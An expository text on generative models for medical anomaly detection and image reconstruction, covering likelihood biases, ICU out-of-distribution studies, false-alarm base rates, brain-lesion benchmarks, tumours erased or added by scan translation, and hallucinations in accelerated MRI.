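Part of a VAE's bias comes from the formula that scores its reconstructions. Many VAEs treat a pixel's brightness x, between 0 and 1, as a probability, and score the reconstructed value r as x log r + (1 − x) log(1 − r). A perfect reconstruction scores 0 for a black pixel but −0.69 for a mid-grey one, so dark images have an advantage however well the model fits them. In 2022, Chauhan and colleagues proposed subtracting the score of a perfect reconstruction, which leaves only the error. This method assumes that the VAE reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly, but the VAEs in the skin-lesion experiments reconstructed ink and rulers well. Choi, Jang and Alemi instead looked at the other part of the VAE's objective, the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution for an image and the model's overall distribution of codes.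 For a VAE trained on clothing, this term detected digits with an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.423 for the approximate likelihood.

### Patients unlike those in the training data

Unfamiliar patients are harder to detect in hospital records because they often differ from familiar ones in combinations of ordinary measurements. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) studied programs that use data from the first 48 hours to predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. They used 21,139 stays from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-III database) and 38,072 from hospitals across the United States (eICU). They described each stay with 588 numbers, such as the average heart rate or the lowest blood pressure over some period.

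The researchers removed one group of patients at a time from the training data and tested whether the detectors flagged those patients as unfamiliar. The groups included women or men, Black or white patients, emergency or planned admissions, and patients with epilepsy, kidney failure, thyroid disorders or complicated hypertension. They also tested newborns, whom the study's age limit had already excluded. Most of the detectors relied on the uncertainty of the mortality classifier, measured for example with dropout, a Bayesian network or one of three kinds of ensemble. Two modelled the patients' data instead: probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA), which fits a Gaussian that varies mainly along a few directions, and an autoencoder, which scores a patient by reconstruction error.

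The detectors reliably identified only the newborns. The most worrying failure was on emergency admissions, where the detectors did barely better than guessing and the mortality predictions also got worse. The AUROC for predicting death in this group was 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for most of the neural networks on the general test set. A hospital that had trained its program without emergency patients would get poor predictions for them with no reliable warning. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that many groups were hard to detect because their data overlapped with the training population's, even when many of their measurements differed on average.

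Most of the classifier-based detectors also failed to detect gross errors in the data. When the researchers multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by up to 10,000, the detectors' uncertainty usually fell as the error grew, and the AUROC dropped well below 0.5. This happens because a classifier can become more confident as an input moves away from the decision boundary, even where it has no training data. For example, if a one-variable classifier outputs 1/(1 + e^(−x)), x = 2 gives a probability of 88% and x = 20 gives almost 100%. PPCA, the autoencoder, the Bayesian network and one of the ensembles handled these errors better.

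The two density-based detectors were also the best at distinguishing the Boston patients from those in the other database. This shift did little harm, however, because the mortality predictions transferred well between the databases. The shift to emergency admissions was hard to detect but did more harm. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether the predictions are still correct.

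Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, obtained better results with intensive-care records from Amsterdam. The program was meant to predict whether a patient would die or return to intensive care within seven days of discharge, so the familiar patients in the main test were those on their last day in the unit. They compared six detectors: PPCA, an autoencoder, a VAE, a normalizing flow, a method that compares a patient's local density with that of the nearest neighbours, and a neural network with a built-in measure of distance from the training data.

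The flow was usually the best detector. It almost perfectly distinguished patients on their last day from those who were four to five days from discharge. It also detected patients receiving certain heart and blood-pressure drugs, with AUROCs as high as 0.97 to 0.98, and Covid-19 patients, with an AUROC above 0.90. PPCA, the autoencoder and the VAE scored above 0.70 on the Covid-19 patients. But the Covid-19 records came from a separate data collection, so the detectors may have responded partly to differences in how the data were recorded.

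Patients transferred to other hospitals were harder to detect than those who died. The flow also did poorly on patients who died and had an autopsy, in a version of the data where 84 of the 150 variables were categorical. Zadorozhny and colleagues suspect that the categorical variables caused this, because flows handle them badly, but the autopsy group had only four patients, too few to support any explanation.

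A plain likelihood from a flow worked surprisingly well, given its failures on images. Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest that those failures come from correlations between neighbouring pixels, which patient records do not have. Their patient groups may also have been easier to detect, since a patient on a ventilator differs visibly from one about to leave intensive care. Ulmer and colleagues did not test a flow, so it is unclear whether one would have detected their emergency admissions. Neither study tried a background model or a complexity correction.

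Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, still consider likelihood-based detectors limited in reliability because some unfamiliar inputs receive high likelihoods. They propose a batch test based on a probabilistic circuit, a model that builds a distribution over many variables from simple distributions over a few. The test compares the average likelihoods at many points inside the circuit with the values expected for familiar data, and can show which variables have shifted. They report better detection than with likelihood or typicality alone on tabular data and handwritten digits. The method currently handles only discrete variables, so a hospital would first have to sort blood pressures and laboratory values into categories. It also tests patients as a group, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether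 to trust the prediction for one of them.

### How many alarms are real

All these AUROCs leave out how common anomalies are. Suppose that 1 case in 1,000 is anomalous, and that a detector catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal cases. The odds that an alarm is real are

(1/999) × (0.95/0.05) ≈ 0.019,

or a probability of about 1.9%. Among 100,000 cases, the detector would raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, and miss five anomalies.

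Tests with equal numbers of normal and anomalous cases can hide this problem. Choi, Jang and Alemi tested their ensemble on 492 fraudulent and 492 normal credit-card transactions. At a threshold that caught 95% of the fraud, it flagged 15.2% of the normal transactions, so about 86% of the alarms were real. If fraud made up one transaction in 1,000 and these rates stayed the same, only about 0.6% of the alarms would be real.

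The false positive rate can also change after a hospital has set the threshold. If a shift in the inputs doubles the rate from 5% to 10% and leaves the sensitivity unchanged, there are 9,990 false alarms, and only 0.9% of all alarms are real. If the scores of normal cases follow a Gaussian, the rate doubles when their mean rises by only 0.36 standard deviations, and a new scanner or laboratory method might well cause a rise of that size.

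A shift in the other direction is harder to notice. Suppose anomalies' scores follow a Gaussian with the same spread, and all scores fall by 0.36 standard deviations. The false positive rate drops from 5% to 2.2%, which looks like an improvement, but the detector now misses about 10% of anomalies instead of 5%.

False alarms take up time and can make staff ignore the real ones. Checking the 5,090 alarms at five minutes each would take about 424 hours, or 840 hours if the false positive rate doubled. If staff dismissed half of the alarms without looking, they would act on only 47.5% of the anomalies, even though the detector caught 95%. The detector may also raise false alarms for the patients who most need a prediction. In the Amsterdam data, only 4.9% of patients died or returned to intensive care, and Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that a density model can wrongly flag such a small group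 as unfamiliar.

When an anomaly detector misses an unfamiliar case, the diagnostic program treats it as normal, and its prediction may look as trustworthy as any other. A doctor might then send home a patient whose risk the program has underestimated, or choose an antibiotic for the wrong bacterium. Ulmer and colleagues point out that a hospital may treat several such patients before noticing that the predictions have become worse.

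With bacterial DNA, missed anomalies are a larger problem than false alarms because unfamiliar fragments are so common. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 fragments come from unknown bacteria. At the error rates given above for the likelihood ratio, a detector would catch 80% of these and wrongly flag 47.4% of the familiar fragments, so about 72% of its alarms would be real. But it would pass about 330 fragments to the classifier as familiar, and 120 of them (36%) would come from bacteria the classifier cannot name. With the plain likelihood, this share would be 47%.

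## Finding brain lesions as departures from healthy anatomy

A likelihood or a reconstruction error gives each patient a single score. A radiologist reading a brain scan also needs to know where the anomaly is, because a tumour or an old stroke may take up a small part of an otherwise normal image. Supervised programs learn to outline lesions from scans that experts have marked voxel by voxel (a voxel is a three-dimensional pixel). This marking is expensive and covers only the diseases that experts chose to mark. Unsupervised anomaly detection trains only on scans of healthy people, so in principle it can find lesions of any kind.

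### Reconstructing a healthy version of the scan

Most of these methods start by training a generative model on healthy brains. The model then receives a patient's scan x and produces a reconstruction x̂, which should show the same brain without the lesion. Researchers call this a pseudo-healthy image. Subtracting one from the other at every voxel gives an anomaly map,

r = |x − x̂|,

and the program marks every voxel where r exceeds a threshold τ.

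An autoencoder obtains x̂ by compressing the scan into a short code and decoding it. The code has room only for patterns common in healthy brains, so x̂ should leave out the lesion. VAEs work similarly. A basic GAN has no encoder, so one has to search for the random numbers z whose generated image is closest to the scan.

A diffusion model adds noise to the patient's scan, but stops well before only noise remains:

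x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε.

Here ε is random noise, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise gets stronger. The model then removes the noise step by step. It has learned to do this on healthy brains, so it should use healthy anatomy to fill in whatever the noise has hidden.

The right amount of noise depends on the size of the lesion. Suppose a lesion is 0.4 brighter than its surroundings, ε has a standard deviation of 1, and a = 0.5, which gives scan and noise equal weight. Averaging over n voxels shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so a lesion of n voxels stands out by 0.4√n standard deviations. This is 1.2 for a lesion of 9 voxels and 12 for a tumour of 900. The noise hides the small lesion but leaves the tumour visible enough for the model to restore it. To hide the tumour equally well, the noise would have to be ten times stronger relative to the scan, and the model would then have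 to invent much of the healthy anatomy too. Some diffusion methods therefore use coarse noise, in patches many voxels wide, to cover large lesions without erasing all the fine detail.

ANDi, another diffusion method, measures the model's error at many noise levels and takes the geometric mean, without producing a finished pseudo-healthy image. The geometric mean reduces the effect of a large error at a single noise level. If the errors at three levels are all 0.4, both the ordinary and the geometric mean are 0.4. If they are 1.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the ordinary mean is still 0.4 but the geometric mean is only 0.14.

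Feature-based methods compare features of the scan instead of its brightness. A network trained on ordinary photographs extracts these features from each part of the scan. PatchCore, which engineers developed to find defects in manufactured goods, stores features from healthy scans and measures how far each part of a new scan lies from the nearest stored example. Other methods train a second network to reconstruct the features of healthy scans, then look for places in a new scan where the reconstruction fails. The features can be coarse. UniAD, one of these reconstruction methods, divides a slice of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Each cell covers 16 by 16 millimetres of brain, so a lesion 4 millimetres across fills about 5% of it.

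### Why a better reconstruction can hide the lesion

Reconstruction-based methods need a model that reproduces healthy tissue accurately and lesions badly, but training on healthy scans does nothing to ensure that lesions are reproduced badly. If a lesion is 0.30 brighter than healthy tissue, a powerful model might reproduce healthy tissue to within 0.02 but also copy 90% of the lesion's extra brightness, leaving a difference of only 0.03 on the anomaly map. A weaker model might remove the lesion completely, leaving the full 0.30 difference, but blur the brain's folds so much that their edges differ by 0.35. Any threshold low enough to catch the lesion would then also flag the folds.

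*Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (Mahé, Bannier and colleagues, 2025) calls this the reconstruction paradox. It reviews 33 studies of brain MRI and CT: nine of autoencoders, nine of VAEs, four of GANs and eleven of diffusion models. The scores for tumours overlapped considerably between the four families, and more complex models did not consistently score better. The paradox may be one reason, but the studies differed too much in their data and scoring for the review to establish that.

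Better evidence comes from a benchmark that tested eight methods on the same scans. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) noticed that many methods detected lesions best before their training converged. For example, they kept the version of ANDi from step 30,000 of 100,000. With further training, a model can get better at its training task but worse at finding lesions. Choosing when to stop requires scans with marked lesions, so even these "unsupervised" methods depended on some labels.

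The most accurate method in the benchmark, Disyre, deals with the conflict by training on artificial lesions. It inserts shapes with random textures and brightness into healthy scans and trains a model to remove them and restore the original. This approach assumes that real lesions resemble the artificial ones. Disyre also distorts its training scans and varies their brightness, and it did worse without this step. Frotscher and colleagues did not try the same step with the other methods, so it may account for part of Disyre's lead.

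A model can mark the lesion correctly and still produce a poor pseudo-healthy image, because it may have altered healthy tissue elsewhere by amounts just below the threshold. In 2025, Bercea and colleagues proposed three measures of the image itself, which Mahé and colleagues describe. The first scores how natural the reconstruction looks. The second uses the Fréchet distance to test whether reconstructions of diseased brains are close to healthy ones as a group. The third checks whether the model changed the lesion and left the healthy regions alone. In a study with several radiologists, models that scored better on such measures produced images the radiologists found more plausible. However, a plausible image can still misrepresent the patient's anatomy, and only the third measure addresses this problem.

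### Which brains count as healthy

An unsupervised detector learns what is healthy only from its training scans. If some of the supposedly healthy people have lesions, the model learns to reproduce lesions. Behrendt, Bengs and Rogge (2022), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI using Deep Learning*, added varying numbers of unhealthy scans to a healthy training set and found that even a few noticeably reduced detection. Mahé and colleagues, who cite this work, put the harmful share as low as 3%. In a training set of 3,000, that would be about 90 scans, which a single careless screening step could let through.

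Behrendt and colleagues reduced the damage from diseased scans in the training set by removing scans with unusually high reconstruction errors during training. This works because a model trained mostly on healthy brains reconstructs the few diseased ones poorly at first. But like the uncertainty filter for skin photographs, this filter could also remove rare healthy cases, such as scans of volunteers over 80.

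The choice of training data can also introduce contamination. In 11 of the 33 studies in the review, the healthy training data came from the same collection as the diseased test cases. Some researchers train on the slices of a patient's scan that contain no visible lesion. A growing tumour pushes the surrounding brain aside, so these slices may still show displaced anatomy, which the model learns as normal.

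Careful screening of healthy volunteers avoids this problem, but the volunteers may all be alike. The widely used young-adult part of the Human Connectome Project contains only people aged 22 to 35. UK Biobank has scanned about 50,000 people, but they are healthier and wealthier than the general population. This is dataset bias, because patients at a stroke clinic are very different from these volunteers.

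### The 2025 benchmark

Frotscher and colleagues trained models on 2,976 T1-weighted and 2,972 T2-weighted scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89, from six scanners. T1 and T2 are two MRI settings. Fluid is dark on a T1 scan, while both fluid and many lesions are bright on a T2 scan. The test set had 2,221 T1 and 1,262 T2 scans of healthy people and of patients with tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis or white matter hyperintensities, which are small bright spots that become more common with age. The paper mentions six models in its text but lists eight in its tables. Frotscher developed one of them, ANDi, and the team invited the developers of the others to check its implementations of their methods.

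The main measure was the Dice score. If X is the set of voxels that the program marks and Y the set that the experts marked, then

Dice = 2|X ∩ Y| / (|X| + |Y|).

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. If the program and the experts each mark 1,000 voxels and agree on 600 of them, the score is 0.6.

Many earlier studies chose the threshold τ that gave the highest Dice score on the test set, which requires knowing where the lesions are. The test set often contained only one disease, so the threshold suited that disease. Frotscher and colleagues also computed the highest Dice score on the test set, but they fixed a threshold for each method beforehand as well, using a validation set of about 92 scans that covered all the lesion types. The table gives the average Dice scores at the fixed thresholds. RIAD, IterMask, ANDi and Disyre compare reconstructed images, and the other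 four compare features.

| Method | Tumour, T1 | Tumour, T2 | Stroke, familiar scanners | Stroke, new scanners | Multiple sclerosis, T2 | Hyperintensities, T1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RIAD | 0.161 | 0.236 | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.050 | 0.042 |
| IterMask | 0.297 | 0.257 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| ANDi | 0.232 | 0.425 | 0.281 | 0.209 | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| Disyre | 0.264 | 0.645 | 0.432 | 0.384 | 0.172 | 0.109 |
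| FAE | 0.437 | 0.467 | 0.183 | 0.166 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| UniAD | 0.239 | 0.381 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.055 | 0.044 |
| RD | 0.231 | 0.283 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| PatchCore | 0.321 | 0.372 | 0.148 | 0.149 | 0.015 | 0.049 |

The paper's summary reports scores ranging from about 0.03 to 0.65, although some scores at the fixed thresholds were as low as 0.015. Disyre did best in every case except T1 scans of tumours, where FAE did much better.

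Tuning the threshold on the test set makes almost no difference for large, bright lesions. It raises Disyre's score for tumours on T2 scans from 0.645 to 0.646. The effect is much larger for small lesions. PatchCore's score for multiple sclerosis on T2 scans rises to 0.058, nearly four times its score at the fixed threshold. Even the fixed thresholds are somewhat favourable, because the validation scans came from the same patient collections as the test scans. A hospital looking for an unanticipated disease would have no such scans.

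The literature has the same weakness, as ten of the 28 studies in the review that report Dice scores chose the threshold on the test set. For tumours, scores ranged from 0.301 to 0.770 with thresholds set by other means, and reached 0.851 with thresholds tuned on the test set. For stroke, they ranged from 0.148 to 0.331, and reached 0.416 with tuning. Most scores for multiple sclerosis were between 0.055 and 0.482, although one early study reported 0.605.

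Small lesions clearly get lower scores, partly because of how the Dice score is calculated. Suppose a program outlines a lesion perfectly but also flags 500 healthy voxels elsewhere. The Dice score is 0.98 if the lesion has 10,000 voxels and 0.29 if it has 100. Frotscher and colleagues conclude that the methods missed small and faint lesions more often, which is plausible, but an overlap score cannot show how many lesions were missed completely. None of the 33 studies in the review counted detected lesions either. That count would matter more than the outline to a doctor who only needs to know whether to look more closely.

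The AUROC has the opposite fault and can make a poor detector of small lesions look good, because nearly all voxels are healthy. On multiple sclerosis scans, one study in the review reported a voxel-level AUROC of 0.886 but a Dice score of only 0.173, even with the threshold tuned on the test set.

### Scanners, age and sex

Frotscher and colleagues measured the effect of the scanner by comparing stroke patients scanned on machines represented in the training data with patients who had similar amounts of damaged tissue but were scanned on other machines. Disyre and ANDi did significantly worse on the new machines when the lesions were large. The difference was smaller for small lesions, perhaps because scores were low on every machine. Most feature-based methods were hardly affected, but Disyre on new scanners still scored more than twice as high as any feature-based method on familiar ones.

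The feature-based methods were also less stable across groups of healthy people. In one group of volunteers, whose scans resembled the training data, PatchCore wrongly flagged 0.032% of voxels on T1 scans. In another group, scanned on older machines with weaker magnets, it flagged 1.84%. In a brain of 1.2 million cubic-millimetre voxels, those rates amount to 0.4 and 22 millilitres of falsely flagged tissue. Frotscher and colleagues attribute the increase to lower image quality and the small number of such scans in the training set, though the groups may also have differed in age. Six of the eight methods had their highest false positive rate on the scans from older machines. The other two, Disyre and ANDi, had theirs on a third group, scanned on more powerful machines that probably included models absent from the training data.

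To test the effects of age and sex, the researchers used scans of 725 healthy people from the Human Connectome Project's study of ageing. The false positive rate rose with age for every method. As people get older, the brain shrinks and the fluid-filled spaces inside it, called ventricles, grow. Suppose a 75-year-old has 45 millilitres of fluid in the ventricles, but the model reconstructs them at 25 millilitres, which is more typical of its training scans. The reconstruction then shows brain tissue where the patient has fluid, and the anomaly map marks a 20-millilitre rim around the edge of the ventricles. On a T1 scan, an old stroke can also look like a fluid-filled space where tissue used to be, so raising the threshold to ignore the rim may hide the stroke as well.

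The training set covered a wide range of ages, but judging by the sizes of the source collections, nearly 60% of the scans came from two studies of people aged 35 or younger. Some of the false positives may also be real findings. The benchmark counts every flagged voxel in a healthy volunteer as an error, but many older volunteers probably have white matter hyperintensities, which it counts as lesions in patients.

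All eight methods also flagged more tissue in men than in women. On T1 scans, FAE flagged 1.05% of voxels in men and 0.60% in women, while Disyre flagged 0.138% in men and 0.101% in women. Even Disyre's figure for men equals about 1.7 millilitres in a brain of 1.2 million voxels, roughly the volume of 25 round lesions 5 millimetres across. The benchmark does not establish the cause, but it may be brain size, since men's brains are larger on average and the researchers aligned the scans without rescaling them.

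Frotscher and colleagues report that the most accurate methods were among the least biased. They measured bias by Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. On T2 scans, Disyre flagged 57% more voxels in men than in women, and FAE only 44% more. Disyre still had the smaller d (0.17, against 0.25 for FAE) because its false positives varied so much from person to person. Disyre produced far fewer false positives overall, which benefits both sexes, but it did not distribute them more equally.

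Collecting more scans of the same kind seems unlikely to help much. When the researchers retrained the models on only 92 of the T1 scans, about 3% of the total, the Dice scores on the validation set hardly changed, except for UniAD, and the false positive rates changed only for UniAD and IterMask. The comparison excludes RIAD, whose training was unstable, and PatchCore, which had used only 92 scans in the main experiment. The test measured false positives only in volunteers whose scans resembled the training data, so it doesn't show whether a few hundred more scans of people over 70, or from older machines, would reduce false positives in those groups.

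### Adjusting for age, or using labels

A hospital could use a higher threshold for older people. Both Frotscher and colleagues and Mahé and colleagues discuss ways of taking age into account, but neither paper reports testing one. Whether a separate threshold works depends on how lesions and ageing together affect the anomaly score. Suppose each scan gets one score with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 0 for healthy young people, 0.5 for healthy older people and 2.5 for patients with lesions, whatever their age. A common threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the healthy young and 12.6% of the healthy old, and catches 80% of patients. Raising the threshold to 2.145 for older people lowers their false positive rate to 5%, but it then catches only 64% of older patients, compared with 80% of younger ones. If the effect of ageing instead adds to that of the lesion, so that older patients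 average 3.0, the higher threshold catches 80% of them, and both age groups have the same detection and false positive rates.

In the benchmark, the Dice score among tumour patients fell with age for only one method, UniAD. This hints at which case is closer to the truth, but the lesions were mostly large and scored at a common threshold, so the result may not hold for small ones. Separate thresholds also need enough healthy people in every group. Dividing the 2,976 training scans by sex, five age bands and six scanners would leave about 50 per group, and a threshold that 5% of them exceed would depend on two or three people.

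A model can instead take the patient's age as an input and reconstruct a healthy brain of that age. The wide ventricles of a 75-year-old would then appear in the reconstruction too and cancel out in the subtraction, while a stroke would remain. This addresses the cause of the false alarms without making the threshold less sensitive. Mahé and colleagues describe such conditional models as emerging work. Their weakness is that they can treat a harmful condition as normal because it is common. If most of the 75-year-olds in the training set have white matter hyperintensities, the model will reproduce them and the detector will stop reporting them. Someone has to decide whether the detector should report them, since that can't be determined from the training data.

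A supervised detector is the better choice where experts have already marked enough lesions. On the standard collection of tumour scans, supervised detectors now routinely reach Dice scores above 0.90, and Mahé and colleagues found that no family of unsupervised methods came close. Comparing these scores with Disyre's 0.645 in the benchmark is not entirely fair, because supervised detectors can combine four types of scan and Disyre received only one. Supervised detectors may also fail on diseases or scanners missing from their training data, which is the main argument for keeping an unsupervised detector alongside them.

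That argument is weaker if the unsupervised detector needs labels too. The benchmark uses 92 labelled validation scans to choose thresholds, other settings and stopping points, and one could use those scans to train a supervised detector instead. Mahé and colleagues cite work by Tak and colleagues in which a large model, pretrained on brain scans, learned to outline tumours from a few marked examples about as well as existing unsupervised methods. Nobody has shown that it can find rare lesions without marked examples. Unsupervised methods are supposed to do this, but they also struggle on NOVA, a recent test collection of rare brain diseases. Mahé and colleagues consider the evidence insufficient for routine clinical use, and call for trials at several hospitals to find out whether radiologists detect more with pseudo-healthy images.

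## Scans in which the model adds or removes anatomy

The methods in the previous section remove lesions from a scan on purpose, and the radiologist still has the original for comparison. Other generative models produce the scan that the radiologist reads. Some turn one type of scan into another, and others build an image from incomplete measurements so that the patient spends less time in the scanner. If such a model removes or adds a tumour, the radiologist may have no correct image to check against.

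### Translating one type of scan into another

Image translation computes one type of scan from another, such as a CT image from an MRI scan, which could spare patients a second examination. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, tested whether translating between two MRI settings, from FLAIR to T1, preserves tumours. They used 1,700 slices of simulated brain scans, half of them with a tumour, and kept 300 for testing. From the other 1,400 they built 11 training sets, in which the share of T1 images with a tumour ranged from 0% to 100%. They trained three kinds of model on each set, 33 models in all. A separate classifier, 80% accurate on the test set, then labelled each translated image as showing a tumour or not.

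The first kind of model, CycleGAN, learns from unpaired images, so its training data do not include both scans of the same patient. Cohen and colleagues kept the FLAIR training images half healthy and half diseased, and changed only the T1 images. As the share of T1 training images with tumours rose, the classifier found tumours in more of the translated images from the same test patients. In the published examples, a CycleGAN trained with only healthy T1 images erased tumours, and one trained with only diseased T1 images added them to healthy brains. The classifier makes mistakes, so the exact share of translated images with tumours is uncertain. If it is 80% accurate on healthy scans, it will find tumours in 20% of them even after a perfect translation. But such mistakes are unlikely to explain why that share rose with the share of tumours in the training images.

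The training objective explains the result. The discriminator D compares real T1 images b with translated images f(a), and its training maximizes

E_b[log D(b)] + E_a[log(1 − D(f(a)))].

The first average runs over all the real T1 images and the second over all the translations. Nothing in the formula links a translated image to the patient it came from. The translator f does best when its outputs, as a group, have the same distribution as the T1 images. If 50% of the FLAIR images show a tumour but only 20% of the T1 images do, f must erase at least 30 of every 50 tumours to match the distribution perfectly. Even if both shares were 50%, a translator that erased every tumour and added one to every healthy brain could still match it perfectly.

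As a safeguard against added or removed anatomy, CycleGAN uses a second network, g, to translate the result f(a) back, and training penalizes the difference |g(f(a)) − a|. However, Cohen and colleagues point out that when f removes a tumour from the translated T1 image, it can encode the missing information in that image in some other form. The network g could then restore the tumour from a pattern too faint for a radiologist to notice.

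The other two kinds of model learned from paired scans, so their FLAIR and T1 training images always had the same share of tumours. One was a conditional GAN, whose discriminator receives the FLAIR and T1 images together and can penalize a mismatch. The classifier's labels for its translations were more stable, but the pixel error still changed with the share of tumours. The other kind has no discriminator and minimizes the absolute difference from the true T1 image at each pixel. It was the least affected, and had large errors only when it translated tumours after training on none. Even after training only on slices with tumours, it could translate healthy ones, probably because slices with tumours also contain healthy tissue.

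Counting tumours also understates the changes, because in some test images the tumour's size varied between models even though the classifier gave the right answer for all 33.

Cohen and colleagues call their demonstration a caricature, and few real collections consist entirely of tumour scans or contain none. But a hospital could create a milder version by combining FLAIR scans of its cancer patients with T1 scans of healthy volunteers. Cohen and colleagues advise against giving translated images to doctors for interpretation, but do not object to using them as extra training data for other programs.

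### What the measurements leave open

A reconstruction model has to match more than a distribution, because it receives measurements of the patient in the scanner. An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, which describe how strongly the image contains coarse and fine patterns in each direction. A CT scanner measures how much X-ray radiation passes through the body along many lines. A simple model of both is

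y = Ax + e,

where x is the image, A is a matrix that describes the scanner, e is noise and y contains the measurements. (For CT, y is the logarithm of the measured intensity.) An accelerated MRI scan skips many of the frequencies to save time. There are then fewer measurements than pixels, and many different images would give the same y.

The null space of A is the set of all changes v to the image for which Av = 0. Adding such a change to an image x leaves the measurements the same, because A(x + v) = Ax. For example, if a scanner recorded only the sum of two pixels, a sum of 8 could come from pixels of 4 and 4 or of 1 and 7, and no algorithm could tell these apart. In an accelerated MRI scan, the null space contains every pattern made up entirely of skipped frequencies.

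What a model puts there follows from Bayes' theorem, by which p(x|y) is proportional to p(y|x)p(x). For two images x and x + v that differ only in the null space, the factor p(y|x) is the same, so

p(x + v | y) / p(x | y) = p(x + v) / p(x).

The ratio no longer depends on the measurements, only on the prior p(x), which is how likely each image is before anyone scans the patient. A generative model replaces this prior with a density learned from training scans, so the null-space part of its reconstruction is a guess based on other people's anatomy.

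Noise also hides changes that are close to the null space. If each measurement has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the log-likelihood of the true image exceeds that of one altered by v by ‖Av‖²/(2σ²) nats on average. When ‖Av‖ is half of σ, the difference is 0.125 nats, which changes the odds by a factor of only 1.13.

### A lesion missing from nearly every draw

A patient's measurements may be equally consistent with a small lesion being present or absent. If such lesions appear in 0.1% of the training images but in 10% of a clinic's patients, a model that samples from its posterior without error will show the lesion once in 1,000 draws. The correct rate for the clinic's patients is 100 in 1,000.

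If a radiologist asks for 100 draws to check how certain the image is, there is about a 90% chance that none of them will show the lesion. Their agreement reflects only the prior, so it does not confirm that the lesion is absent. An uncertainty map, which shows the standard deviation of the draws at each pixel, misleads in the same way. If the lesion would be 0.30 brighter than the tissue around it, the standard deviation there is 0.30 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 0.009. With the clinic's share of lesions, it would be 0.09. A network that outputs only the average of the possible images would show the lesion at a thousandth of its real contrast.

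The sampler in this example has no model bias, and all the error comes from dataset bias. Importance weights could correct it in principle, with a weight of 100 for each draw with the lesion and 0.9 for each draw without it. But it takes about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of getting even one with the lesion. The clinic would also have to know what share of its own scans show the lesion.

Better measurements reduce this error slowly. If new data favour the lesion by 9 to 1, the correct probability for a patient at the clinic rises from 10% to 50%, while the model's probability rises only from 0.1% to 0.9%. Conversely, a model trained at this clinic and then used to screen a general population would show the lesion in one draw out of ten, although only one person in 1,000 has it.

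### How much error is unavoidable

Radiologists have seen such errors for years. In 2020, the organizers of fastMRI, a public collection of raw MRI measurements of knees and brains, held a contest to reconstruct images from a fraction of the measurements. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) notes that even some of the highest-ranked entries contained hallucinations. These were false brain structures in entries that used deep learning, according to *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) reproduces two examples from earlier publications. In one, the network added a sulcus, a groove in the surface of the brain. In the other, it removed the signs of a torn meniscus in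 the knee.

Programs in clinical use have similar faults. Iagaru and colleagues quote a study of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial program for accelerated MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences had new artifacts. That figure is not a hallucination rate, because artifacts don't always look like anatomy. In two patients, however, the artifacts could have been mistaken for temporal lobe lesions, which other scans ruled out.

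Some of this error would remain with any algorithm. Iagaru and colleagues define the feasible set of y as all the realistic images that could have produced y with noise no larger than ε. Let x and x′ be two images in this set, a distance D apart, and let z be the reconstruction. By the triangle inequality,

‖x − z‖ + ‖z − x′‖ ≥ D,

so z is at least D/2 away from one of them. Either could be the patient's true anatomy, and no training can guarantee a smaller error. There is also an upper limit. If z is realistic and fits the measurements, it belongs to the feasible set itself, so its error cannot exceed the diameter of the set, which is the largest distance between any two members.

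Their main theorem concerns algorithms that fit the measurements and give nearly the same image every time. For any size below half the diameter of the feasible set, such an algorithm will hallucinate a detail of that size for at least one image in the set. Adding noise to the training data does not prevent this. Possible remedies are to take more measurements, which shrinks the set, or to output several clearly different images. The theorem does not establish how often the hallucination occurs. The image on which the algorithm fails could belong to one patient in ten or one in a billion, depending on which patients the clinic sees.

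In an experiment with handwritten digits, a gap in the training data caused hallucinations only when noise made the measurements ambiguous. Iagaru and colleagues trained networks to sharpen blurred digits and left every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. Without noise, no two blurred digits in the collection were identical, and even the digits missing from training were restored almost perfectly. Hallucinations appeared when the researchers added noise, and increased with its strength. One network turned a 4 into a 9.

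### Pasting a cyst into a scan

Nobody can list every image in a real patient's feasible set, but researchers can search for some of them. Iagaru and colleagues first searched more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI for two with matching measurements, but found no pair close enough. Their second method is to construct a match by hand. The user takes a detail from another patient's scan, removes every frequency that the scanner measured, and blends the rest into the reconstruction. If the result looks realistic, the detail can't be ruled out from the measurements, but if the detail no longer looks realistic, it would have shown up in them.

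The researchers tested this on brain scans with eightfold acceleration, using a U-Net, a network that turns the flawed image from an accelerated scan into a clean one. A pineal cyst (a fluid-filled sac near the centre of the brain) still looked realistic after they deleted the part of its signal that the scanner measures, and so did images with blood vessels added or removed. None of these changes appeared in the U-Net's reconstructions, so if a patient really had that cyst, the network would have produced a clean image without it. A pasted mass lost much of its appearance because the scanner had measured part of its signal, but it was unclear whether the altered image was still realistic.

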